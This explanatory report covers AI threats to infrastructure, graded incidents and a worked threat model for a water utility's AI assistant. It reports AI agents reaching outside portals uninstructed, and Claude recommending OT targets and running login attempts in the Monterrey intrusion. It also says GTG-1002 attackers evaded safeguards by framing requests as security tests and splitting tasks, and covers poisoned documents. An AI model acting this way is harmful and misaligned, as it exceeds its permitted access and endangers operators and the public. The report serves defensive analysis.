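Under the proposed rule, an operator would have to report a serious incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it happened, and a ransom payment within 24 hours. CISA estimated that about 316,000 organisations in 16 sectors would have to comply, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026). Many small businesses would be exempt, although some would still have to report because of what they do. The exemption could leave incidents at small operators unreported, and these operators are also the least likely to investigate an incident thoroughly.

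Reports made under the rule would probably show more about how far attacks get than about the part AI played in them. The rule covers incidents that actually jeopardise a system or its information and that are "substantial", for example because they seriously disrupt operations or threaten safety. If a technician spots a false passage in a manual before anyone relies on it, the operator probably wouldn't have to report it. After 72 hours, few victims will know whether the intruder used a model. They would have to send further reports as they learned more, and those could still show whether one was used.

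CISA also introduced a more detailed incident report form on 9 November. It has questions about whether an incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking or an insider, and it records the attacker's behaviour using terms from ATT&CK, MITRE's general catalogue of intrusions. Neither Mascellino nor MeriTalk mentions a question about AI. ATT&CK's terms describe actions such as stealing a password, which usually look the same whether a person or an AI agent carried them out. A question about AI, with "unknown" as one of the answers, would at least show how often victims had checked whether AI was used.

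Better reporting won't necessarily produce better public statistics. A federal programme can protect voluntary reports from disclosure, which encourages operators to be frank but keeps the details from outside analysts. CISA can use the reports to connect related attacks and warn other targets, and an operator may benefit more from such a warning than from an accurate national count.

### Designing for a threat that nobody has seen

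An operator can't wait for a threat to be realised if the first case could kill people, but it also can't defend against every threat somebody can imagine. Thapa and colleagues left out of their survey any speculative risk that had no concrete mechanism for affecting infrastructure. An operator can apply the same test by leaving a threat out of the design until somebody can describe a path from the attacker to equipment such as a pump.

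For threats that pass the test, the size of the possible loss can settle the matter even when the probability is unknown. Suppose that a separate mechanism to limit chlorine dosing costs $20,000 a year, and that it would prevent a poisoning that would cost $50 million. These are invented figures. The mechanism pays for itself if the yearly chance of the poisoning, without it, is more than

$20,000 / $50,000,000 = 0.04%

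or 1 in 2,500. The record of 100 utilities without an incident can't rule out a risk of 3%, which is 75 times higher. By the rule of three, it would take about 7,500 years of operation without an incident, added up across utilities, to bring the upper bound down to 0.04%. Even that would assume perfect reporting and attackers who never improve. In this example, the lack of known attacks is no argument for leaving the mechanism out.

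The same reasoning could justify endless spending if the operator considered each frightening threat separately. Choosing protections that work against many causes helps to avoid this. A limit on chlorine dosing stops a wrong command whether it came from a poisoned model, a stolen password, drift or a tired operator, so realised threats and ordinary accidents may already justify its cost. The cost of a filter that recognises one laboratory attack is much harder to justify this way.

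The time needed to change a protection also matters. An operator can update a filter or retrain its staff within weeks, so it can adjust those measures as evidence shows techniques moving from feasible to realised. Interlocks, manual valves and network separation are much harder to add later, and the equipment around them may stay in place for decades. The operator should choose these protections mainly by the worst harm a wrong output could cause, because the evidence about attackers will change many times during the equipment's life.

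## Which AI threats to infrastructure have been realised?

Attackers have used AI models against infrastructure operators, and attackers have also stopped pumps and started fires by tampering with industrial controllers. In the best-documented cases, the attacks with clear evidence of AI use caused no known physical damage, and investigators have not established what part, if any, AI played in the damaging ones.

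Cyberattacks of any kind seldom seem to have physical effects. Waterfall Security Solutions, an Israeli security vendor, counted 57 worldwide in 2025 that did, according to TechTarget. The article doesn't explain Waterfall's method, which could change the figure a great deal. For example, a campaign against 30 water systems might count as one attack or as 30, and the count might or might not include a plant that its own staff shut down as a precaution after an attack on office computers. The figure also doesn't show how often AI contributes to such attacks.

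### The Monterrey water utility

In January 2026, an intruder broke into the office network of the water and drainage utility serving Monterrey, Mexico. The same intruder attacked several Mexican government organisations between December 2025 and February 2026. Researchers at Gambit Security recovered a large amount of material from the campaign and asked Dragos to examine the part about the utility. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* describes more than 350 artefacts, most of them malicious programs written by AI.

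The intruder had Anthropic's Claude plan the intrusion, write the attack software and revise it when something failed, and used OpenAI's GPT models to process the stolen data and produce reports in Spanish. Claude's main program was 17,000 lines long, but its methods were publicly available. The advantage was speed, as the models reduced days or weeks of programming to hours.

The intruder told Claude to explore the office network but did not ask it to look for industrial equipment. Claude found a server that carries data between the plant and the office, recognised that it might lead to the utility's OT, and recommended it as a priority target. SecurityWeek's *Claude AI Guided Hackers Toward OT Assets During Water Utility Intrusion* reports that Claude then researched the product and directed two rounds of automated login attempts. All of them failed, and the intruder went back to stealing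 data elsewhere. Dragos found no evidence that the intruder had reached any control system.

An intruder who knew nothing about OT might have passed over that server as another office machine. The main change Dragos sees is that AI makes industrial systems more visible to people already inside an office network. Dragos saw no new ability to attack the industrial equipment itself. The server's login stopped the attempt, so the case doesn't show what Claude could have done after logging in.

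In this attack, Claude chose and carried out many of the steps, but a person set its tasks and received its results. Dragos calls Claude the "primary technical executor" of the intrusion, but also writes that it does not see real attackers using autonomous AI to disrupt industrial systems. These statements are compatible because a model can do most of the technical work without deciding whom to attack or why.

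Neither Dragos nor SecurityWeek quotes a statement from Anthropic or OpenAI, whose logs would show more exactly how often the intruder stepped in. Anthropic (2026) reported in September that it had disrupted a series of cyber operations that used Claude over the previous six months, a period that began after the Monterrey campaign ended. Dragos sells OT monitoring and uses the case to argue that operators need more of it. Its finding that the models added no new industrial skills is easier to trust because it would not help Dragos sell anything.

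*AI-Assisted Cyberattack Targets Mexican Water Utility*, an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, classifies the case as an AI incident because the intruder stole data from government systems. The classification is reasonable, but a reader who saw only the title and label could easily conclude, mistakenly, that AI had interfered with a city's water.

### The US warning about Siemens controllers

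On 19 August 2026, five US agencies warned that attackers were using AI-generated programs against Siemens PLCs in the United States, mainly in manufacturing, energy, water, chemicals, food and commercial buildings. In NSA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), the agencies describe the activity as reconnaissance and capability development. They call it "not a theoretical risk" but report no physical damage, and they mention disruption, injuries and broken equipment only as possible consequences.

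Both descriptions can be true. "Not theoretical" means that real attackers are targeting real equipment, while "reconnaissance" describes how far they have got. Such activity can justify a warning even before it causes any damage.

"Reconnaissance" may understate how far the attackers have got. The agencies say attackers are already reading and writing data in the controllers' memory. Writing data goes further than reconnaissance, but it doesn't necessarily affect the process, since the changed value could be a tank's target level or a number the equipment never uses. The agencies think the attackers may be exploring, testing what works, or getting into position for a later attack. *U.S. Agencies Warn of Hackers Actively Attacking Siemens S7 PLCs* (2026), a summary from George Mason University's Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI, describes testing as well as reconnaissance,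 "rather than confirmed destructive attacks". On that evidence the case belongs under access, possibly with early attempts at control.

People used AI models to help them write and improve their programs. The agencies do not explain how they know that a model wrote the code. They may have intelligence they cannot publish, but outsiders cannot verify the claim.

The preparation is worrying even without damage, because the targeted controllers include versions made for safety functions. An attacker who learned to alter one might be able to weaken a safety interlock. The agencies mostly give familiar advice, such as disconnecting controllers from the internet, installing updates and restricting who can change settings, which a utility would have good reason to follow even if no attacker had ever used AI.

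### Water systems in Minnesota and other states

Three weeks earlier, in late July, attackers had interfered with more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota over two days. Most of the confirmed cases involved equipment for monitoring and controlling the water systems remotely, including PLCs, according to CBS News' *U.S. investigating whether Iran was behind cyberattack on Minnesota water systems*.

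The effects varied by town. In Braham, the attack shut down the well and the treatment plant. Workers noticed the fault before any automatic alarm, isolated the affected system, restored a backup and restarted the plant in about 90 minutes. A stop that long would use only about 3% of the water in the town's tower, which normally holds about two days' supply. South St. Paul switched to manual operation and kept its water and wastewater services running. WaterWorld's *Cyberattacks targeting U.S. water systems prompt renewed focus on utility cybersecurity* reports similar manual work in Plymouth and Maple Plain, and attacks on nine systems in Michigan. Officials reported no contamination in either state.

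State officials' count of 30 includes every system where investigators found evidence of malicious activity, whether or not anyone lost water, according to FOX 9's *Cyberattack targets 30+ water systems in Minnesota*. The FBI said utilities in at least seven states had reported attacks that degraded their operations. The physical effects were limited, but in some towns the attackers affected water pressure, and officials advised residents to boil their water as a precaution.

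Investigators have not established that AI played any role in these attacks. Readers could easily think otherwise, because the Siemens warning came out while the water attacks were still in the news. Sabin (2026), in *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack*, connects the two by describing the target of the AI-generated program as a device that played a key role in the water attacks. But the FBI named Allen-Bradley PLCs in the water attacks, not Siemens ones. The Siemens warning also does not identify the attackers, according to Drives & Controls' *Cyberattackers are using AI to find vulnerable Siemens PLCs, US warns* (2026).

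The same people may still have been responsible for both. The agencies say that attacks on PLCs extend well beyond Siemens equipment, and a group that uses AI against one make of controller could use it against another. This justifies investigating a connection but doesn't establish one. The number of towns doesn't show that AI was used either, because a conventional program can contact thousands of exposed controllers.

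At the time, investigators suspected Iranian hackers but were also considering whether someone else had posed as them to inflame the conflict between Iran and the United States. CBS News reports that neither Minnesota nor the federal government had publicly blamed anyone.

### French supermarkets, a British power plant and ships

The most damaging of these cases began on 11 October 2026, when attackers changed the defrost settings on refrigeration controllers at more than 700 shops in France. IntelFusions' *Iranian OT hackers add AI to their attack workflow* (2026) reports fires, damaged equipment and food losses estimated in the tens of millions of euros. On 9 November, France blamed Shahid Kaveh, a unit of the Iranian Revolutionary Guards' cyber command. A wider wave of attacks across Europe followed the same month.

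There is some evidence that the people responsible use AI. The threat-intelligence company Recorded Future tracks a group known as CyberAv3ngers, which probably belongs to Shahid Kaveh. In October 2024, OpenAI banned accounts linked to the group for using ChatGPT to research industrial equipment and develop attack programs. This is good evidence of AI assistance because OpenAI could see the requests. *Iran's hackers are gearing up for AI-powered disruption* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Recorded Future has since found signs that the group runs its own software for accessing several AI models. Researchers also saw traffic between computers that probably belong to the group and servers that host Claude.

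That traffic suggests the group uses AI but does not show what for. Recorded Future believes the group or an affiliate is probably behind the European attacks, but it has not independently linked the group's computers to the attacks or determined whether AI played any role.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was less careful when he said in November that Iran had used "a Chinese model" in the French attack. Freedom Bunker's *Chinese-Built AI Hacking Machine Lets Any Idiot Infiltrate Systems* (2026) notes that he offered no evidence, and Chinese state media denied it. An Israeli incident responder told the US broadcaster NPR that AI appeared to be helping Iranian hackers understand refrigeration equipment quickly. His opinion carries more weight because he deals with such attacks, but it is tentative and much weaker evidence than a recovered program or a provider's log.

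AI could certainly have helped the attackers. The security company Claroty used it to recreate six months of its own manual research on the same make of refrigeration equipment in 28 minutes, for about $6. But Claroty already knew what the research should find, which makes it much easier to direct a model and recognise a correct answer. The experiment also doesn't show that the attackers used AI.

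The group had also been improving for some time. In late 2023 it mostly left political messages on the screens of industrial equipment. Between February 2025 and August 2026 it went from attacking one manufacturer's equipment to attacking equipment from several manufacturers, according to researchers quoted in The Hacker News' *Iran-Linked Hackers Escalate Campaign Targeting U.S. and U.K. Water and Energy Systems* (2026). AI may have sped this up, but eighteen months of practice may have done so too. Sean Tufts of Claroty told Sabin that the war between Iran and the United States has done more than AI to increase attacks on industrial systems.

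The public knows less about two other suspected Iranian attacks. The Telegraph reported in August that Iranian-backed hackers had broken into a British power plant, which then shut down for four days without affecting the wider electricity supply. Key details were missing, including the type of plant and the equipment the attackers reached. In November, US officials were investigating possible Iranian ties to cyberattacks on as many as 50 commercial ships. Sabin's articles don't report an AI role in either case.

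### How much have models done on their own?

In November 2025, Anthropic made the best-known claim of a largely autonomous attack. It described an espionage campaign, which it called GTG-1002, and attributed it to a state-sponsored group operating out of China. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that the attackers used Claude for 80% to 90% of the operational work, including scanning networks, writing attack code and packaging stolen data, while people provided strategic oversight. The attackers got past Claude's safeguards by presenting their requests as security tests and splitting the work into pieces that looked harmless.

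Critics complained that Anthropic had published too little technical evidence for others to check the claim. Companies that report an attack often release details such as malicious files or the attackers' network addresses, which other defenders can use to search their own records for the same intruder. Without these, outsiders had to rely on Anthropic's reading of its own logs. The company also had mixed motives, because it was embarrassing that spies had misused its product, but publicising the attack also advertised how capable the product was.

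The complaint is strongest against the figure of 80% to 90%, because a share of "the work" depends on how one measures it. Suppose that an operation has 1,000 steps, and that a model carries out 900 of them at one second each while people carry out 100 at three minutes each. These are invented numbers. The model has then done 90% of the steps in 15 minutes, and the people have spent five hours on the rest. Measured by time, the model's share is

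15 / (15 + 300) ≈ 5%

Neither figure is wrong, but they give very different impressions of how much the attackers still had to do themselves.

The Monterrey case makes it more believable that Claude can do most of the technical work of a real intrusion, because researchers outside Anthropic examined the recovered programs and concluded that it had done so there. This doesn't confirm what happened in GTG-1002. Anthropic did not name that campaign's victims, so outsiders can't tell whether any of them ran critical infrastructure.

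Evidence of attacks by AI agents has grown since then. In November 2026 the FBI warned about a freely available framework whose agents turn a plain-language goal into commands and carry them out with little further help. Freedom Bunker reports that various attackers had used it since at least August against organisations in many sectors, including energy and healthcare. Some went from choosing a target to gaining high-level access in under three hours. The framework works with outside AI models, and attackers mostly chose cheap Chinese ones. Its developer withdrew the public version in October after reports of abuse, but copies still circulate.

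The best-known victims so far were customers of a cloud backup service, and the FBI also cited thefts of personal data from South Korean financial institutions. These were intrusions into office systems, so they don't contradict Dragos's view that autonomous AI attacks on industrial equipment have not appeared. But the Monterrey intrusion also began in an office network, and operators now have less time to notice an intruder there before the intruder starts looking for a way into the plant.

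Operators' reports are harder to interpret. Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption* (2026) describes a survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, in which 58% of respondents reported seeing malware that adapts to avoid detection in industrial systems. One in five reported attempts to deceive site staff with faked voices or video. Only 18% were very confident that their tools could detect and respond to an AI-enabled attack. If most operators doubt their ability to recognise such attacks, they may have mistaken ordinary malware for AI-enabled malware and missed real cases. The survey is therefore better evidence of what worries operators than of how often attackers used AI.

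### Agents that nobody told to attack

AI developers' own agents have also reached outside systems without anyone telling them to. In June 2026, one reached an online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The intrusion at Hugging Face the following month was similar. The Medicare case shows that an agent can reach a public service that its developer did not intend to involve. It isn't evidence that an agent could disrupt a hospital's work, because an insurance portal doesn't run medical equipment.

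Such cases are hard to classify. AI's part was clearly execution, but ATLAS reserves its highest grade for techniques that a threat actor has used, and in these cases nobody set out to attack the victim. They also fit none of the usual three roles of target, weapon and dependency well, because nobody manipulated the agent or used it as a weapon, and the organisation it reached did not depend on it.

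This weakens the idea that obscurity protects an operator. A criminal may ignore a small utility because an attack on it wouldn't be profitable, but an agent pursuing an unrelated task doesn't need a profit and may try to get in if the utility's system is reachable and seems useful. The same passwords and network barriers would help against both.

The response should be different, though. A utility that finds an unknown intruder during an international crisis may suspect a hostile government. But if the intruder is a developer's agent, the quickest remedy may be to contact the developer, which can stop it. The developer should also have detailed logs, so investigators have a better chance of finding out what the AI did than after an ordinary attack.

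### Has anyone attacked the AI in a control system?

Attackers have targeted AI systems in ordinary businesses. In August, Microsoft (2026) reported observing attacks on three kinds of software used with AI models: a gateway that connects applications to models, a platform that retrieves documents for them, and a system that automates workflows. Such software brings passwords, data and connections together in one place, so an attacker can gain from breaking into it without changing what any model does. The criminals behind the compromised LiteLLM packages also sought passwords. EchoLeak did manipulate a model, but researchers carried out that attack.

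None of the cases described here is a confirmed attack on the AI component of a working control system. One likely reason is that attackers have had easier options. In Minnesota and France, they could interfere with controllers directly, without having to deceive a model that advised the controllers' owners.

The lack of a confirmed case is also weak evidence that no such attack has happened, because many operators don't know what their AI systems can control. In the SANS survey, 37% of organisations had deployed or were piloting AI for automation, production optimisation or process control. Among AI systems already in operation, 26% could send data or commands back to the control system, most of them through a cloud connection. Respondents did not know whether another 26% could do this, so the true share might be anywhere from 26% to 52%.

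This uncertainty arises partly because an AI company, a cloud provider and an equipment vendor may each supply one piece of such a system, and none of them documents what the combination can do, according to Help Net Security. Michael Hoffman, who wrote the survey, describes how an attacker who compromised the connection could push a temperature or pressure beyond what the equipment can handle. This is a plausible path to physical harm, but Hoffman presents it as a risk, not as something that has happened.

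Reports of cyberattacks also leave out failures that have no attacker, so they give no indication of how often AI fails as a dependency.

### The cases graded

In the table, "undetermined" means there is some reason to suspect AI but not enough evidence to settle the question. "None established" means the published accounts contain no evidence of AI in the attack itself.

| Case | AI's part | How far it went | Main uncertainty |
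|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002, reported November 2025 | Execution, with human oversight | Access; victims not named | Outsiders can't check Anthropic's logs |
| Monterrey water utility, January 2026 | Execution, under human direction | Access to the office network; failed attempt to enter OT | How closely the intruder directed Claude |
| Australian Medicare portal, June 2026 | Execution, without an instruction to attack | Access to an outside portal | How to grade a case with no human attacker |
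| US water systems, July 2026 | None established | Physical effect: equipment stopped and pressure changed in some towns | Who was responsible |
| British power plant, reported August 2026 | None established | Physical effect: four-day shutdown | Type of plant and equipment affected |
| Siemens controllers, August 2026 | Assistance | Access, possibly with early attempts at control | How the agencies know that AI wrote the programs |
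| Business AI platforms, reported August 2026 | Target, through the software around the models | Attacks on office systems | Whether similar attacks have reached industrial AI |
| Attacks with the agent framework, from August 2026 | Execution | Access, with theft of data | What happened at the energy and healthcare organisations |
| French supermarkets, October 2026 | Undetermined | Physical effect: fires, damaged equipment and spoiled food | Whether the attackers used AI, and for what |

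## How would an operator threat-model one AI system?

Suppose a regional water utility supplies 150,000 people from one treatment works. It pays a vendor for an AI assistant, which runs on the vendor's computers and reads manuals, work orders and data exported from the plant. When staff ask how to save energy or fix a recurring fault, the assistant drafts a change to how the plant runs. An engineer approves or rejects the draft, and an operator enters approved changes by hand. The utility and all the figures about it are fictional.

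The assistant can't send a command to any equipment, so it can cause physical harm only through the people who act on its drafts.

### Starting from the harm

The utility could start with the physical events it could not tolerate and work backwards to the digital routes by which someone could cause them. A list of everything that might go wrong with the assistant would never end. Researchers at Idaho National Laboratory (INL), a US government laboratory, developed this method after meeting the same problem on a larger scale. Oberhaus (2025) recounts in *Consequence-driven Cyber-informed engineering* that they spent years finding and closing weaknesses in the country's energy systems before they concluded that nobody could patch them all. They decided that operators also needed physical backstops to limit the damage if an attack succeeded.

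Freeman, Johnson and St. Michel (2020), in *CCE Phase 1*, divide the method into four phases:

1. The team decides which events would be catastrophic and ranks them.
2. It maps the systems behind each event and looks for "unverified trust", meaning places where one part relies on another without checking it.
3. It works out what an attacker would have to know and reach in order to cause the event.
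4. It changes the engineering or the working procedures so that a digital attack can no longer have that physical effect. If it can't do this, it uses the results of phase 3 to watch for an attacker's preparations.

The team assumes throughout that the attacker is already inside, holds every password, understands the process and has the right equipment and expertise. It focuses on how bad an event would be and largely ignores whether anybody intends to cause it. This approach is pessimistic, but it stops people from dismissing an event because they can't imagine who would want to cause it.

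The method can also save effort. INL worked with a large natural gas company to find out how an attacker could cut the supply to power stations. The team examined thousands of miles of pipeline and narrowed the threat to a handful of compressor stations and digital assets.

The water utility has to define how much harm is too much and which systems it will examine. It might choose any event that somebody could cause through the treatment works, the pumping stations or the systems connected to them, and that would injure customers or leave 10,000 of them without water for a day. The team then lists possible events, including ones that have resulted from human error, engineering failures or natural disasters, and drops those that nobody could cause digitally. It would drop a landslide but keep a burst main, because somebody could also burst a main by digitally raising the water pressure.

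Freeman and colleagues score each event on several criteria, usually with 0 for no impact, 1 for low, 3 for medium and 5 for high. The utility's scores might look like this:

| Event | Area | Duration | Safety | Cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe water reaches customers | 5 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 18 |
| The main supply pipe to the northern towns bursts | 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 14 |
| The largest pumps break down and need replacing | 3 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 12 |
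| The assistant is unavailable for a week | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 |

The last row shows one advantage of starting from the harm. A team that started from the assistant might spend weeks on keeping it online, even though the plant ran without it until last year. But adding up scores can mislead. An accident that killed one worker and had little other effect would score 1 + 1 + 5 + 1 = 8, lower than the score for broken pumps, so the utility should treat any 5 for safety as unacceptable, whatever the total.

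Idaho National Laboratory (INL) runs its full engagements with organisations that it considers highly critical to national security, according to its *Tier 1 Engagement Expectations* (2021). INL had completed more than 35 comprehensive training and security engagements by July 2025, so a regional water utility will probably have to apply the method itself. The essential step is to bring people who understand the pumps and people who understand the network together in the same room for a few afternoons.

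After ranking by severity, the utility still has to decide how to spend its money. Peterson (2021), who writes about industrial security, prefers to ask where the next dollar or hour will reduce risk the most. He also points out that INL's method includes a detailed conventional security assessment and allows for measures that make an attack less likely. The utility can use severity to choose what to study, then compare remedies by how much risk they remove.

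### Data flows and trust boundaries

The utility would trace paths to all of the top three events. The path to the burst pipe is the easiest to follow. The northern main carries water up to a hilltop reservoir that serves 60,000 people. It is old and can safely take 8 bar, and a pressure switch stops the pumps at 9 bar. This switch is the safety interlock, because it works separately from the control system.

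The next step is to draw every flow of information that ends in a change to those pumps.

| Flow | What crosses | Who could alter it |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers to the document library | Manuals and safety notices | Anyone who can send a convincing document |
| Contractors to the work-order system | Fault reports and comments | A contractor, or someone with a contractor's password |
| Plant to office to vendor | Copies of pressures, flows and tank levels | An intruder in the plant network or on the export server |
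| Vendor to assistant | The model, its standing instructions and updates | The vendor, its suppliers, or an intruder at either |
| Assistant to engineer | A draft change with reasons | Anyone who has influenced the flows above |
| Engineer to operator to pumps | New settings | Either employee, or someone with access to the operator's screen |

Every row crosses a trust boundary. Staff are most likely to overlook the one between the assistant and the engineer, because the draft appears in the utility's own software, under its logo, even though the text may come from a stranger.

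The diagram should also include information that bypasses the assistant. In this case, the maintenance team looks up the correct pressure switch setting in the same document library that the assistant reads, a connection nobody would find by examining the assistant alone.

### Attackers and paths to the burst pipe

Thapa and colleagues' survey covers five kinds of attacker: opportunists, people with inside help, criminal groups, hacktivists and states. They would have different uses for this assistant. A criminal group would probably rather steal the vendor's files and demand a ransom than burst a pipe. A hacktivist wants a visible result and could email a forged safety notice without breaking into anything. A contractor with a grudge can write in the work orders and may already know which pipe is weakest. A state might have the patience to compromise the vendor and wait. An opportunist who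 found a password for the operator's screen would have no reason to use the assistant.

The team can sort the paths by the part that AI plays in each:

- **AI as the target.** Someone plants a false document, alters the exported data or tampers with a model update, and the assistant drafts a harmful change.
- **AI as the attacker's tool.** Someone with a stolen password uses a model of their own to learn how the pumps work, then raises the pressure directly.
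- **AI as a dependency.** The assistant uses an outdated manual or misreads a table, and drafts the same harmful change without any attacker.

All three paths end at the same pipe, and the pressure switch is a safeguard against each of them. A safeguard near the pipe can therefore also protect against paths the team has not thought of.

### Calculating one path

The team decides to calculate the path in which an attacker sends the utility a notice that appears to come from the pipe's manufacturer. In it, the attacker claims that new tests have shown the pipe to be safe up to 12 bar. An employee files the notice in the document library. Some months later, an engineer asks how to reduce the electricity bill, and the assistant suggests pumping at 11 bar to fill the reservoir faster at night, when power is cheap. The notice contains no instruction to the model, so a filter for prompt injection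 would not catch it.

The team gives each step an illustrative figure:

- A false document of this kind gets into the library 0.2 times a year, or once in five years.
- The assistant repeats the false limit in a draft with a probability of 0.3.
- Staff accept the draft with a probability of 0.2.
- The pressure switch fails to stop the pumps with a probability of 0.01.

Multiplying them gives the expected frequency of a burst by this path:

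0.2 × 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.00012 a year

That is about once in 8,300 years. But each probability has to be the chance of that step given that all the earlier steps have happened. The 0.01 might come from the manufacturer's tests, in which switches failed because of worn contacts or loose wires. Those tests do not cover a switch that somebody has set wrongly.

In this plant, somebody probably would. With the switch still set to 9 bar, the pumps would stop every time the operator tried to run them at 11. A technician would look up the pipe's limit to see whether the switch needed adjusting, find the forged notice, and raise the setting. If this happened half the time, the calculation would become

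0.2 × 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.006 a year

or about once in 170 years. The risk is fifty times higher, although the attacker has done nothing more and every component works as designed. The interlock has failed because it depended on the same false information as the draft it was supposed to guard against.

Even a suspicion of such a link matters. If the team thinks there is a 10% chance that the switch shares the false data, its overall probability of failure is

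0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.059

and the frequency of a burst is about 0.0007 a year, six times the original estimate. Around 85% of that risk comes from the one-in-ten chance of a shared source. Buying a more reliable switch would barely help, whereas finding out where its setting comes from would help a great deal.

The same reasoning applies to the engineer. If she checks the draft against the notice it cites, the two will agree. Suppose this raises the chance that she accepts the draft from 0.2 to 0.8. With the shared interlock, the rate is then 0.024 a year, or about once in 42 years. For an independent check, she needs the pipe's original design drawings or a phone number for the manufacturer that did not come from the notice.

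### Are the figures worth anything?

One objection is that the team made these numbers up. Nobody has statistics on how often attackers forge safety notices for water utilities, and multiplying four guesses can make the result look like a measurement, so nobody should repeat "once in 8,300 years" to the board as a prediction.

The calculation is more useful for testing a decision. Suppose that the utility could fit a mechanical relief valve, which lets water out of the pipe when the pressure overcomes a spring, whatever any software or document says. The valve would cost $15,000 a year, including maintenance, and a burst would cost $20 million. Ignoring the small chance that the valve itself fails, it pays for itself if it prevents bursts that would otherwise happen more often than

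$15,000 / $20,000,000 = 0.00075 a year

The team can then replace each guess with a range, vary one figure at a time, and see which figures move the result across that line.

| Assumption | Plausible range | Bursts a year | Could it justify the valve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A false document enters | 0.05 to 1 a year | 0.00003 to 0.0006 | No |
| The assistant repeats it | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.00004 to 0.00036 | No |
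| Staff accept it | 0.05 to 0.8 | 0.00003 to 0.00048 | No |
| The interlock fails | 0.005 to 0.5 | 0.00006 to 0.006 | Yes |

Of the four, only the interlock changes the decision by itself. It is also the easiest to investigate, because an engineer can find out in an afternoon where the switch's setting comes from and who is allowed to change it. The team does not have to determine how many forgers there are.

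Changing one figure at a time can miss the effect of several being high together. If the first three were all at the top of their ranges, the result would be 0.0072 a year and the valve would be worth buying even with an independent switch. A persistent attacker could push them that high by sending many notices and rewriting the ones that failed. INL takes this case seriously by assuming that a capable attacker is already inside. If the first three steps are certain to succeed, the chance of a burst is 1% with an independent interlock and 50% with one that shares the false data.

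The calculation also covers only one path. Honest mistakes in documents could start the same chain of events, and if they were as frequent as forgeries, the risk would double. With the 10% chance of a shared source, the total would be about 0.0014 a year, enough to justify the valve.

### Controls, with their costs and weaknesses

CISA and its partner agencies recommend several controls that apply to this assistant, but they also suggest first asking whether an established capability would meet the need without AI. Conventional scheduling software can already schedule pumping for when electricity is cheap, without processing emails from unknown senders.

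In the design that CISA prefers, the plant sends data out and the assistant has no standing access to the plant. Where the data has to reach business networks, the agencies recommend one-way transfers through intermediate storage that the operator audits. The utility pays for the extra equipment, and the vendor can't log in to fix a fault in the plant. Operators also have to type in each approved change, which takes time and introduces typing errors. The design doesn't protect against the forged notice, because an engineer who believes the false limit can still apply it in the plant.

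**Human approval.** CISA advises operators to put an AI system's recommendations through their existing change process. Approving changes keeps staff in practice and lets them use knowledge the assistant lacks, for example that the northern main burst twice in the 1990s. The main drawback is the time it takes. If the assistant produces 15 drafts a day and each takes 10 minutes to check properly, an engineer spends two and a half hours a day checking them.

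Automation bias and a long run of harmless drafts can make approval routine. The utility could require a full check only for drafts that change a limit, an alarm or an interlock, and let the engineer deal quickly with the others. For each full check, she would record which independent source she used. CISA suggests training staff to compare AI outputs with alternative sensors or their own senses, but a gauge can't show what pressure an old pipe will withstand. The engineer has to get that information from a document with a separate origin.

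The utility can also measure how well approval works by inserting false drafts and counting how many of them staff accept. It would cancel the accepted drafts before they reach the plant. If staff accept 4 out of 20, the estimated acceptance rate is 20%, but with so few trials the true rate could be anywhere from about 6% to 44%. The tests may annoy staff who feel their employer is trying to trick them, so managers should announce the programme but not the dates.

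**Returning to conventional or manual control.** CISA wants operators to set thresholds at which they stop using an AI system and return to ordinary automation or manual control. Their existing safety and incident procedures should also cover how the AI can fail and how to bypass or replace it. This utility would therefore need a record of the last settings known to be safe, and staff who can plan a day's pumping without help. Staff could keep in practice by working without the assistant one day a month.

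That practice looks wasteful while the assistant works well, and operators become more tempted to drop it as experienced staff leave. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, argue that operators should build in resilience now, before reversing course becomes difficult and prohibitively expensive. They compare the spread of AI with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and took on cyber threats that they still struggle with. A fallback only helps if somebody notices a reason to use it, and a flawed but plausible draft from an assistant that seems to be working normally would not cross any threshold.

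**A right to disable AI features.** CISA advises operators to agree with vendors on when they can switch AI features on and off, and to keep that control themselves. A small customer may have to pay more for this or accept the vendor's standard terms. The right is of little use if the vendor has built the assistant into the only screen where staff can see their work orders, so the utility should try switching the assistant off before signing the contract. Disabling the assistant also doesn't undo earlier changes. If staff discover a forged notice, they need to know which settings have come from the assistant's drafts since the notice arrived. CISA recommends logging AI decisions under a separate identity from those of people and other machines, which would make that search possible.

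**Testing away from the live plant.** CISA says operators should begin on test equipment, move on to realistic systems that include real hardware, and only then try the AI in production. Simulated controllers make this faster and cheaper when the test doesn't depend on physical effects. The water utility could put a forged notice into a copy of the document library and see whether the assistant repeats it, which would replace the guess of 0.3 with a measurement. But the test would cover only the forgeries the team thought of and the model version it tested, and it would probably miss a backdoor.

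None of these five controls removes the link between the forged notice and the pressure switch. Removing it takes an engineering change that limits the physical consequences of an attack, which Idaho National Laboratory's *Cyber-Informed Engineering Implementation Guide* calls a deterministic mitigation. The relief valve is one example, if the engineer who sets its spring uses the original pipe drawings. A valve can stick, though, so it needs inspection every year.

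A cheaper change is to forbid anyone to alter the switch based on a document in the shared library. The utility can now roughly answer Peterson's question about the next dollar. With the shared interlock, this path costs it an average of 0.006 × $20 million = $120,000 a year. Halving how often staff accept false drafts would save $60,000 of that. Giving the switch an independent source for its setting would save nearly $118,000 and might take an engineer two days. Once the utility is confident that this change has worked, the valve would save only about $2,400 a year on this path, so the case for buying it would depend on the other paths and any remaining doubt about the change.

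### When to do it again

CISA recommends updating threat models regularly to include new attacks on AI. Some changes should trigger an immediate review because they alter a particular part of the threat model.

| Change | What it affects | What the utility should redo |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant gains permission to enter approved changes itself | The boundary between advice and control | The whole model, as if for a new system |
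| The vendor updates the AI model | The chance that the assistant repeats a false document | The tests with forged notices |
| Criminals use a technique that only researchers had shown before | How often attacks begin, and who can carry them out | The ranges for the early steps |
| The assistant starts to read a new source, such as incoming email | The ways in for an outsider | The data-flow table |
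| The approving engineer leaves, or the number of drafts doubles | The chance that staff accept a false draft | The tests with planted drafts |
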